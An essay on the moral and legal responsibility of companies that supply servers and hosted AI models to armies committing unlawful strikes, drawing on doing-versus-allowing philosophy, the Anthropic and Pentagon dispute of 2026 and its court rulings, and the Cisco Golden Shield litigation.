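How often someone helps matters when many small acts of help add up to one wrong, but it matters less when a single act contributes as much as many would. A's single delivery of servers does so if every strike depends on them.

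D's help is also closer to the strikes. Lepora and Goodin hold that a helper is less responsible when many choices by other people lie between her act and the wrong. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* argues, however, that another person's free choice to pull the trigger does not by itself make the man who got him to do it less to blame than a man who shoots his victim himself. That seems right for a man who wants his victim dead, but suppliers do not usually want that, and for them those choices matter mainly because they make misuse less certain. In January the unit might have used A's servers lawfully, while by August D knows how the unit chooses its targets. Closeness therefore increases D's blame mostly by increasing its knowledge, which the responsibility factor already covers.

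A continuing supplier can also be worse because it can adapt its product to the user's plan. Lepora and Goodin distinguish helpers who only do what a plan requires from those who adopt the plan and adjust their actions to make it work. A could not adjust anything after the sale, but C can change its July version to fix a difficulty the unit had in May. If the difficulty was that the model kept warning about children, and C removed the warnings, C is much worse than a supplier that kept shipping an unchanged product.

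### Help that has to be renewed

The argument from continuity relies on a different contrast between A, whose help was complete in January, and D, whose help lasts only as long as D keeps providing it.

*Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (McMahan 1993) gives this contrast moral importance in cases of life-saving aid. Someone who withdraws aid that is complete and self-sustaining kills the person who dies as a result. If the aid was still in progress and needed more from him, he only lets the person die. The idea behind this test carries over to helping with crimes. When the unit opens a target file on A's server in August, A is doing nothing, whereas D is at work on every answer the unit receives.

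The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a related distinction drawn by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A person does harm by keeping a harmful sequence of events going when it would otherwise have stopped, but only allows harm by failing to stop a sequence already under way. B keeps a sequence going when it repairs a broken server so that the unit can resume its strikes, and D does so by providing answers, while A only fails to stop one.

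Warren Quinn, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, has a case that bears on D's excuse that its software answers by itself. A passenger on a train sees a person tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train but lets it run on because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, even though he does not move, because he wants the train to keep going and it does. D's managers likewise leave the service running because they want it to run.

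Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If they are right, what D does in August is harder to justify than what A does in August.

But this compares D's help with A's inactivity. A helped in January by selling servers to the unit, which was just as active as D's answering the unit's requests in August. Both suppliers contributed actively, so the distinction between doing and allowing does not separate them.

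A defender of the argument could say that what a person is doing now matters more than what she did months ago. Ingmar Persson, whose work the encyclopedia also covers, calls this a "present-self focus" and finds it mysterious. The focus makes sense when deciding what to do, because D's managers can change what they do on 2 June, while A cannot change what it did on 1 January. It makes much less sense for assigning blame in December, after both the sale and the answers.

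Two hypothetical bombers kill the same people and know the same things. The first spends a single morning planting 92 bombs, with timers set so that one goes off each day from 1 June to 31 August. The second plants one bomb every morning for the same 92 days. Hardly anyone would think better of the first because he finished planting early.

The second bomber did have 91 chances to change his mind after seeing what his first bomb had done, and he took none of them. That shows he is determined, or callous. The first bomber might have been just as callous if he had needed to plant another bomb each day, or he might have been sick with remorse by 3 June. Because he acted on only one morning, we know less about what sort of person he is, but what he did was no less terrible.

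Shelly Kagan warns against assuming that a factor which makes no difference in one pair of cases makes no difference in any other, so continuing might matter in cases quite unlike the bombers'. But anyone who thinks that continuing in itself makes D worse should be able to explain why it does not make the second bomber worse.

Suppliers rarely resemble the two bombers, because they usually know more later than they did at the start. A sold to an army with no particular record, and D continued after reading about the dead. That is a strong reason to blame D more, but the reason is what D knew when it helped rather than the fact that it continued. Continuing matters because it gives a supplier time to learn more and then requires it to decide again.

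### What A owes in August

A may still have duties after the sale. In a case from the encyclopedia, a woman poisons a teapot in the morning, and her victim will drink from it in the afternoon unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she allows her earlier act to become a killing.

Nathan Hanna uses such cases to show that her position lies between doing harm and merely allowing it. If she could either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning, it seems she should warn her victim, although normally she should save the five. But she may not deliver the warning in time by running over an innocent person who is blocking the road. Her earlier act gives her a special duty to her victim, but that duty has limits.

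Unlike the poisoner, A meant no harm, and the unit's own choices led to the strikes. But an innocent mistake can also create a special duty. A shopkeeper who discovers that he has sold rat poison in a sugar bag must try to reach the customer, even after the sale is over. Once A learns what the unit does with its servers, it has more reason than a stranger to help investigators. If it refuses, that is a new fault, even though the January sale was innocent.

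### Does switching off D do harm?

If D closes the account and a patrol walks into an ambush that the model's translations would have revealed, D might itself seem to have done harm.

This is much closer to the cases McMahan had in mind. According to the encyclopedia's summary of his view, someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if he provided the protection himself and it either needs more from him or has not yet begun to work. Suppose a firefighter leaves a net standing under a burning building and a woman jumps. If her enemy pulls the net away, he kills her. Now suppose a man's accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of the man's income to a starving village. If the man telephones to stop the payment, he only lets the villagers die, even though he had to act.

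Each warning D provides requires new work from D, so on this test D would be ceasing to help, not doing harm, if it stopped. The same is true of B if it declines a repair and of C if it withholds the July version. But if A had a hidden way to disable the servers it sold, using it in the middle of an operation would count as doing harm, because the servers now belong to the army and run without A. A continuing supplier can therefore end its involvement more easily, since it can stop without taking away anything the army already has.

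Other philosophers classify these cases differently. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett hold that anyone who actively removes a barrier to harm does harm. On their view, it would matter a great deal whether D's software keeps the account open until a manager closes it or lets it expire every Friday unless a manager renews it. D would have to act to end the first account but could end the second by doing nothing. It is hard to believe that the soldiers' claim on D depends on this setting. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put removing barriers in a separate category, harder to justify than allowing harm but easier than doing it.

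People may also choose the label to fit a conclusion they have already reached. The encyclopedia reports experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues suggesting that moral judgements affect whether people describe conduct as doing or allowing. Someone who wants D to leave will call leaving "ceasing to help", while an officer whose patrol depends on the translations will call it an attack on his men.

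How philosophers classify D's withdrawal would not settle the matter anyway. McMahan himself found it hard to believe that how a person brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome. If D's next answers will probably help the unit kill forty people in a market, and leaving will put six soldiers at greater risk, D should give those numbers great weight.

The soldiers' best complaint is that the army relied on D. If the army dismissed its own translators because D had promised a service, the patrols are worse off in June than if D had never come, and D has another reason to withdraw in stages.

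### Sales that cannot be undone

A supplier that knows from the start how the army will use its product may be as blameworthy as one that helps day by day, and may need to take more care before agreeing to help.

Christensen, in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, accepts that selling arms can be permissible, because states need weapons to protect their people. But he argues that a state which arms an oppressive regime becomes complicit in that regime's crimes. He also thinks that nobody should sell certain weapons at all, such as landmines, which go on maiming people long after a war has ended. A landmine needs no maintenance, updates or further contact with its maker, and this is part of what makes it so dangerous. If sellers deserved less blame because their work was finished on delivery, landmine sellers would be among the least blameworthy in the arms trade.

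Lepora and Goodin make a similar point about irreversible acts, which may come long before the wrong and still strongly influence it by locking in the steps that follow. An army that builds its whole targeting system around A's servers may be committed to them for years.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters before a sale. Suppose A and D each think there is a 10 per cent chance that the unit will use their product in crimes for the next five years. If that happens, A's servers will assist the crimes for all 60 months, while D expects to find out and stop after three. A's expected assistance is then six months, and D's is about nine days. A would have to put the risk at 0.5 per cent to match D's figure.

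D loses its advantage if it would not stop. A provider that has promised never to suspend the army's service, or that always finds a reason to delay, should use A's figure when deciding whether to sign.

Suppliers have a duty to consider how their products will be used before selling them. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen imagines an official who approves arms for an outlaw state, meaning one that oppresses its people or attacks its neighbours, without looking at the evidence. The sale happens to make no difference to anyone, and the evidence would have supported expecting this. Christensen still thinks the official acted wrongly, because weapons exist to affect other people and he did not try to find out how these would. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) extends this duty to companies whose AI systems were not made for war, and holds them responsible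 for uses in conflict that they could reasonably foresee. It also suggests that technical precautions could reduce or even eliminate this responsibility. Precautions could plausibly reduce it, but they cannot eliminate the responsibility of a company that sells to a customer it expects to bomb markets.

It is hard to foresee how customers will use what they are supplied, partly because customers change. Christensen (2019), in *Arming the Outlaws*, considers the argument that even an oppressive state may have legitimate reasons to want weapons, such as fending off an invader. A year later, the state may use the same weapons against protesters. A supplier that can withdraw has some protection against such changes, but only if it withdraws when they happen.

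British sales of tear gas to Hong Kong, which Christensen also describes, show how a government can fail to do so. In September 2014 the Hong Kong police used gas from a British firm against peaceful protesters. Britain could not take back the canisters the police already had, but it could have refused to supply more. In July 2015 it licensed a British firm to sell Hong Kong an unlimited quantity of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. When larger protests broke out in 2019, the government said it would issue no new licences but left the existing ones in force.

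The sales before September 2014 and the licence of 2015 involved much the same goods and the same customer. The licence was worse because the government granted it after seeing what the police did with the gas. If officials had predicted this before the first sale, that sale would have been just as bad.

Blaming a supplier simply for continuing would also give companies the wrong incentive. C could avoid the extra blame by selling the army a permanent copy of its model in January and never replacing it. The targeting unit would still have the model in August, and C would have no July delivery to withhold.

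## Three defences of the provider

Supplier D's managers could accept all the facts against them and still deny doing wrong. They might say that the army would have replaced their model with another company's by the next morning, that an elected government decides how its army fights, or that they stayed to keep the targeting unit from doing worse.

### Somebody else would do it

Jonathan Glover examined the first of these arguments in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a scientist considers a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work. But an equally able colleague will take the job if he turns it down, so he accepts it and says that this makes no difference.

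Glover distinguished this from the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime and each eat one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. D therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that each of its answers contributed only slightly to a strike. The bean example does not refute the scientist's excuse, because his refusal would not reduce the stock of weapons at all.

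Glover judged acts mainly by their results, and he thought the scientist's argument could sometimes be sound. But people accept it too easily if they forget side effects, such as the encouragement that one refusal gives to others. He would not go as far as a principle he took from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who wrote that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Someone who followed that principle strictly would refuse to do wrong himself, however much other people suffered as a result.

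Bernard Williams had published a harder version two years earlier. In it, George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously, so his refusal makes things worse. Williams thought it still wasn't obvious that George should take the job, because his opposition to such weapons is central to his life and not just one more item in a calculation. This argument supports an engineer's decision to leave a military project, but it is less clear that a company has commitments of that kind.

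Derek Parfit's reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) applies better to companies. He argues that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If eight companies are ready to supply a murderous unit, each can truthfully say that the other seven would supply it anyway. If that excuses one company, it excuses all eight, and the unit gets its model without any supplier having done wrong.

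### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

The argument also depends on a factual claim that companies rarely have to prove. The Department of War's break with Anthropic is a useful test of that claim because the Department had strong reasons to find a replacement quickly.

On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would cut ties with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". On paper, the Pentagon had one replacement the same day and a choice of suppliers about two months later.

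Getting a model into service takes longer than signing a contract. In May it was unclear whether all eight companies already had authorisation to work on the classified networks, and the Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions. Anthropic had been vetted for 18 months before it was cleared to support classified work. The 180 days the Department allowed for removing Claude also suggest a slow changeover. Of the first companies on GenAI.mil, the AI platform the Department launched in December 2025, only Anthropic also had models in classified work, through the contractor Palantir.

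There are fewer than eight alternatives, because a company that hosts models does not by itself replace one that makes them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, described the eight companies as a mixture of open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS".

No public test shows whether the replacements were as good as Claude at military tasks. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other vendors. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That is evidence that other companies' models could not fully replace everything Anthropic could offer that spring. Lauren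 Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the models "all have different strengths".

So Anthropic's refusal cost the Department some time and possibly some quality. In D's case, time could matter a great deal. Twelve of its answers fed into unlawful strikes between June and August. If those answers came at even intervals and the army needed two months to bring another model into service, D could have kept about eight of them from the unit by leaving on 2 June. If the army needed only a day, D could have kept back one at most. (The unit might have carried out some of the strikes without any model.)

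A continuing provider usually has a weaker claim to be replaceable than a company bidding for a first sale. On 1 January, a competitor could have delivered Supplier A's servers just as well. By June, the army has tested D's model, connected its systems to it and trained staff to use it, and would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another provider.

The Pentagon has since tried to avoid this kind of dependence. Michael said it had recognised that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Each of the eight companies is now easier to replace than Anthropic was in February, though none has become more careful. It would be strange if a company's blame for helping with a crime fell whenever its customer hired another supplier.

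Replaceability should therefore matter much more to the decision to leave than to the judgement of what the provider has already done. D's managers need to know what the army would use instead, and how soon, to judge how much good leaving would do. If the likely replacement is worse, they may have a reason to stay. But D still contributed to the strikes that its answers assisted, just as Gardner's lender contributed to a burglary that would have happened without his tools. A company that tells investors nobody can match its model also cannot consistently use this defence in court.

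### "All lawful uses"

The second defence is that elected governments, rather than AI companies, should decide which lawful military operations to carry out. Voters choose a government, the government commands the army, and legislators and courts can restrain both. An AI company's executives are unelected and have seen little of the intelligence behind an operation. If suppliers could choose which lawful operations to support, part of a country's power to wage war would pass to a few executives.

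Thayer (2026) argues the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

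In autumn 2025, during discussions about a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

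On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until five o'clock on the 27th to accept the wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department and everyone who worked with the Department. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

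Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. He warned the company to be helpful during that time or face "major civil and criminal consequences". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He added that the company would continue to serve the Department for up to six months. By then, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

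Hegseth's formal designation was dated 3 March, but negotiations continued the next morning, when Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here".

### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California court acted first, granting a preliminary injunction later that month. *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* quotes Judge Rita Lin's observation that the government's measures would bar a company from defence contracting if its customer service chatbot ran on Claude. She saw little connection between such broad measures and the government's stated security concerns. According to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using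 Claude.

In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtained AI during a war.

Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the 2010 law that Hegseth had used, because that law concerns sabotage by an adversary. But she did not give Anthropic a right to the Department's business, and wrote that the Department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

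On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government under a broader 2018 law. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Department had acted because Anthropic had refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) contains the passage, in which the majority relies on timing. The Department took no action against Anthropic through years of advocacy, including a long article by Amodei in January 2026, and moved only when the negotiations failed. The majority was also worried about soldiers who might depend on Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes it on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

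Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law was aimed at people who act by deception and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). She added that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

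*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic petitioned in October for a rehearing by the full court, arguing that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not ruled on the petition when Morse wrote about it on 20 November.

### What a government can take responsibility for

Both rulings are about what a government may do to a supplier that refuses. A supplier that agrees must argue instead that the government's decision relieves it of responsibility.

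Deferring to the state sometimes gives the provider, D, at least a partial defence. D's executives may supply the army even if they think a war foolish, since legislators can debate the war and voters can punish the government for it. An army also knows things that its suppliers do not. If the army tells D that a destroyed house was a command post, and independent investigators can check, D has some reason to believe the claim.

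Winning an election does not give a government the right to bomb a market. Soldiers must refuse an order to do that, even though they may be imprisoned for refusing. It would be odd if D, which risks only losing a contract, had a better excuse for helping than a soldier has for obeying. The people in the market also had no vote in the election, so they never gave the government authority over them.

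The defence is weaker still for a company that sells abroad. Van Anraat's customer was also a government, and nobody thinks Saddam Hussein's decisions excused van Anraat. A company that supplies an elected foreign government has a better case, but as an outsider it has no civic duty to defer to that government's policy.

The words "all lawful uses" are a weaker defence for a provider than they seem. They leave open who decides whether a use is lawful, and in practice the customer's own lawyers usually will. But they also mean that the customer never bought help with unlawful strikes. When D reads the report on 1 June, it can therefore refuse to rank targets for the unit without imposing any policy of its own. It only has to ask the army to show that the unit is keeping to the contract.

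A government's public authority therefore gives a provider a fair reason to defer to it on questions of policy and on facts the provider cannot check. That reason is much weaker once there is credible evidence of crimes and the government will not investigate.

### A refusal or a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A company that declines to sell something leaves the military free to get it elsewhere or do without, but a company with a veto can stop an operation already planned around its product.

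Anthropic's two prohibitions were much closer to a refusal to sell than to a veto. They covered types of use, Anthropic stated them in advance, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Amodei also offered several times to help move the Department to another supplier. Michael says Anthropic's leaders proposed handling exceptions through real-time calls, which would have been closer to a veto. The calls would only have added exceptions to a ban the Department already knew about, but that might not have mattered to a commander waiting for an answer.

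If Supplier C tells the army on 2 June that it will not deliver the July version, it is refusing a sale, and the April version keeps working. But if D refuses the unit's targeting requests overnight, the army may have to abandon operations planned around them. The longer an army relies on a hosted service, the more a refusal by its supplier resembles a veto.

D could avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing the rule beforehand. It could commit in its contract to stop ranking targets for a unit after a credible report of unlawful strikes by that unit, until someone independent has investigated. The government would then have accepted the condition when it signed, and commanders could plan for it. But a government might refuse to sign. At the hearing in May, the Department's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios. Clear terms would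 address that worry better than no terms, though under the D.C. Circuit's ruling even openly agreed restrictions may count as a security risk.

### Serving under threat

If D keeps serving the unit because the government has threatened it, its help may not be fully voluntary, and Lepora and Goodin do not blame people for what they do involuntarily. The strength of this defence depends largely on the threat. Losing one customer is an ordinary business risk, and a company that helps with murders to avoid it is putting its revenue first. Hegseth's threat was more serious because it would also have driven away Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. An order under the Defense Production Act would have put even more pressure on the company, since disobeying it could have been illegal.

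None of these threats would normally amount to duress in criminal law. The Rome Statute recognises that defence only where someone faces death or serious bodily harm. American judges at Nuremberg were more generous in the case against Friedrich Flick, a steel magnate who used forced labour. They acquitted four of his associates on that charge because the Nazi state had left them little choice, but convicted Flick and Bernhard Weiss, who had taken steps of their own to get Russian prisoners of war for a railway wagon factory. Similarly, a provider that does the minimum under a real order is in a better position than one that uses the order to sell more.

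A threat also excuses conduct only if the person acted because of the threat. Trump threatened Anthropic with prosecution if it did not help during the six-month transition, but Amodei had already been offering to help. Anthropic had its own reasons not to leave soldiers without a tool they relied on, and in March it offered to continue at nominal cost. So the threat does not make its service involuntary. If Claude had assisted an unlawful strike during those months and Anthropic had known, the company would have had to justify staying by pointing to the danger to soldiers, as D would.

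A provider under threat should at least contest the order where courts are open, and if it says it had no choice, it should be able to show that it did so. Anthropic had two courts available and won in one of them.

### Staying to do some good

The third defence is most persuasive when the provider is careful and the army is going to fight anyway. Such a provider trains its model to notice schools and ambulances, warns officers when a target looks doubtful, and objects when a unit breaks the rules. If the provider left, the army might choose a model without these safeguards, and more civilians would die.

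This could be true, but the provider would need evidence. It could compare civilian deaths from similar missions with and without the model, using figures from someone other than the army. It could also record the times it objected and the army changed its plans.

A lower error rate per strike would not be enough to show that the model did good overall. Suppose an army that chooses its targets by hand makes 100 strikes in a month and 10 per cent of them hit the wrong place. With a model, it chooses faster and makes 300 strikes, of which 5 per cent hit the wrong place. Its error rate has halved, but the number of mistaken strikes has risen from 10 to 15. The overall effect would also depend on what the additional strikes achieved. And if the unit intends to hit the market, a more accurate model would only help it to do so.

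The public record of the Anthropic dispute contains little of this evidence. The Department worked under the two prohibitions for months without treating them as a security risk, so a provider can persuade a military to accept limits, at least formally. There is no published case in which the limits stopped a particular strike. Kahn, who welcomed the May agreements, thought the Pentagon should next train its staff to resist automation bias and understand the models' weaknesses. Such training is a sensible way to make strikes more careful, but an outside trainer could provide it without supplying a model.

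Microsoft's experience with Unit 8200 also counts against the defence, because months of continuing to supply the unit had not stopped the surveillance, and the company ended its part in it by withdrawing services.

D's managers could roughly compare staying with leaving. If D leaves, all twelve harmful answers still reach the unit if the army finds an unfiltered replacement, and none do if it finds no replacement. Suppose that if D stays, its filters catch nine of the twelve and let three through. Staying is then better only if the chance of an unfiltered replacement is more than 25 per cent. If the filters catch only three, the chance would have to be more than 75 per cent. Since a request that leads to a lawful strike can look just like one that leads to a crime, D should not assume that its filters are good.

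The argument for staying has another weakness. Staying looks best when the army could easily replace D, but then the army can also drop D as soon as the filters become a nuisance. D would have much more influence over an army that could not replace it, but leaving would also be more effective, because that army would be in serious difficulty without D.

### The trouble with being able to see

To restrain the unit, D has to know what the unit is doing and be able to change or refuse its answers. A prosecutor would use the same facts against D. If D tells a court that it reviewed the unit's requests every day and blocked the worst of them, it admits that it knew what the unit was doing, and the requests it let through look approved. Supplier C avoids this problem because it sees nothing, but it can't claim to be restraining anyone.

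Courts faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1995 a New York court decided that Prodigy, an American online service, was answerable as a publisher for accusations someone had posted against an investment firm, partly because Prodigy screened the messages on its boards. Another court had earlier excused CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its service. The safest policy for a service was therefore to review nothing. In 1996 Congress passed a law that, among other things, protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

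Military AI providers face an extra penalty that Prodigy did not. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a provider that is willing and able to enforce its restrictions can count as a supply chain risk, whatever its motives. According to CCIA, Judge Henderson complained that this made such a provider "not only a risk but a certainty". Being able to restrain its customer might therefore make a provider both more exposed to a war crimes charge and more likely to lose the contract. It can avoid both risks by building a sealed system and not asking how the system is used, which is bad for people living near targets.

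But the dilemma is less severe than it first appears, because a provider that learns of a crime becomes an accomplice only if it goes on helping. If D reads the unit's requests on 2 June, finds that they match the strikes and stops ranking targets that day, it has a record of acting on what it learned. Under a purpose standard, that record is good evidence that D was trying to prevent the strikes. The danger is greater under a knowledge standard if D keeps ranking targets and tries to catch the unlawful ones itself. It then knows that some will probably get past it, and if three do, it has knowingly risked other people's lives.

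D might be morally justified even then, if leaving would clearly have led to more deaths. But a criminal court probably would not accept fewer deaths overall as a defence to a charge over an attack on one particular market.

A law modelled on the 1996 statute could protect providers that monitor their customers. It should cover the monitoring and a short period in which to act, perhaps the two weeks D needs to withdraw safely, but not continued help with targeting after that. Without this limit, a provider could watch a customer commit crimes for years, keep helping, and still be protected.

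A provider that stays to restrain a customer can also decide in advance what would make it leave, and write that down. Anthropic had two such limits and gave up a great deal of business to keep them, though neither covers unlawful strikes that human officers order. A provider with no limits can keep saying that it does more good by staying, whatever the unit does.

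## Where a claim could be brought

Suppose supplier D's logs connect twelve of its model's answers to unlawful strikes, and its emails show that managers knew what the targeting unit was doing. A woman whose husband died in one of those strikes would have strong evidence of complicity under the knowledge standard. She would still need a court with jurisdiction (the power to hear the case) and a cause of action (a legal right to sue over that kind of wrong). A prosecutor would not need a cause of action, but would need a criminal law that applies to D and the willingness to bring charges under it.

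She would probably have to sue D rather than the army, because most courts treat foreign states as immune from claims over what their armed forces do. But a court cannot find D complicit without deciding that the army acted unlawfully. Judges are often reluctant to make that decision, especially when the army belongs to their own country or a powerful one.

### The International Criminal Court

The ICC could try D's officers and engineers, though not D itself. Prosecutors would have to prove that the defendants acted to facilitate a crime or knew of a group's criminal intention. Unless the UN Security Council refers a conflict to it, the court generally has jurisdiction only over crimes committed in a member state or by a member state's nationals. The United States is not a member, so if D's head of government sales is American, she could usually face charges only over a strike in a member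 state.

The ICC also defers to national authorities that are genuinely investigating the same case, and it cannot hold a trial without the accused present. American law largely forbids public bodies from cooperating with the court, and in 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on its prosecutor and several of its judges. If the head of sales stays in California, the court is unlikely ever to try her.

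### Cisco and the Golden Shield

American civil courts once looked more promising. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear a foreigner's claim for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". Lawyers rarely used it until 1980, when an appeal court in New York allowed a claim over torture in Paraguay. In *Sosa* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges could recognise a few new causes of action under the statute if the international rule was clear and widely accepted and recognising the claim was prudent. Later rulings narrowed this opening. The law firm White & Case's note *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* lists three, which ruled out claims without a close connection to the United States, claims against foreign corporations, and claims whose only link to the country was general corporate activity.

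The case at the end of the opening concerned a technology supplier that had allegedly kept supporting its product for years. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the American networking company Cisco and two of its executives. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) sets out their allegations. The Chinese Communist Party wanted a surveillance system, the Golden Shield, that could find Falun Gong believers online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco pursued the work and won it. In its marketing material, Cisco promised to tailor the system to the party's campaign against Falun Gong, and in its internal files it called believers "viruses". Its engineers in the United States then designed a system that identified believers from patterns in their internet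 use. The authorities used it to arrest and torture thousands of people.

Cisco's engineers in San Jose allegedly kept supporting, upgrading and expanding the system. They later added video surveillance which, combined with facial recognition, became a main way of identifying believers at protests. If all this is true, the case against Cisco was much stronger than the case against D, because Cisco built its system for the persecution and knew its purpose from the start.

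A district court dismissed the claim in 2014. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, revived most of it in 2023. It held that international law recognises aiding and abetting clearly enough to support a claim, and that neither diplomatic concerns nor deference to Congress justified refusing one. It also allowed a claim against the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue individuals over torture and extrajudicial killing carried out under a foreign state's authority. Morgan Christen, one of the three judges, dissented in part, objecting that a ruling against Cisco would require finding that the Chinese government had violated international law, which could seriously damage relations with China.

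On 23 June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the decision. Justice Barrett wrote for six of the nine justices that courts may create no new causes of action under the Alien Tort Statute, mainly because such claims nearly always involve foreign policy and because the power to create rights to sue belongs to Congress. The majority left in place three kinds of claim that lawyers already recognised in 1789, for piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, but none of these would cover someone bombed in a market. The majority also reasoned that, since courts could not create a right to sue over the abuses in China, nobody could be liable for aiding them.

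The torture statute applies to a person who "subjects" someone to torture, and the Court held, eight to one, that this does not include a person who helps the torturer. The statute uses the same verb for extrajudicial killing, so the ruling also protects D's officers if a foreign army uses their model to kill unlawfully. Justices Kagan and Jackson agreed with the majority about this statute, and only Justice Sotomayor would have allowed the claim.

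All three dissented on the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that Cisco had not disputed that international law forbade the alleged abuses and recognised liability for aiding them. She thought judges could consider diplomatic risks case by case, and that the risk here was small because the American government had condemned the persecution for years and China had not asked the Court to dismiss the case. She also cited a 1792 legal opinion by Thomas Jefferson to show that early American officials expected foreigners to use the statute for more than the three old claims.

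Her answer on diplomacy is persuasive about China, but it would be less persuasive in a suit over a close ally's air strikes, because a finding of war crimes could embarrass the government that armed the ally.

The Court did not decide whether Cisco was complicit. The district court had dismissed the case before trial, so the judges had to assume the allegations were true and decide only whether the law allowed the claim. After fifteen years, no court had tested the evidence. Another company therefore could not cite the ruling as proof that building and maintaining such a system is innocent, but it may find the ruling very useful in negotiations. Plaintiffs rarely won under the statute but had sometimes obtained settlements worth millions of dollars, and White & Case suggests that such settlements may now decrease.

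### Contractors for the American military

The widow could still sue under ordinary state law. In many American states, someone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to another person's wrong is also liable for it. The Ukrainian civilians suing Ubiquiti in New York will also need a legal basis other than a new claim under the Alien Tort Statute. D would have further defences if its customer were the American military.

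The main defence comes from *Boyle* (1988). A Marine pilot had drowned, and his father blamed the helicopter's escape hatch, which opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers. Some lower courts later went much further and protected contractors from nearly all claims connected with combat. In 2009, for example, the D.C. Circuit rejected claims by Iraqis who said contractors' employees had abused them at Abu Ghraib prison.

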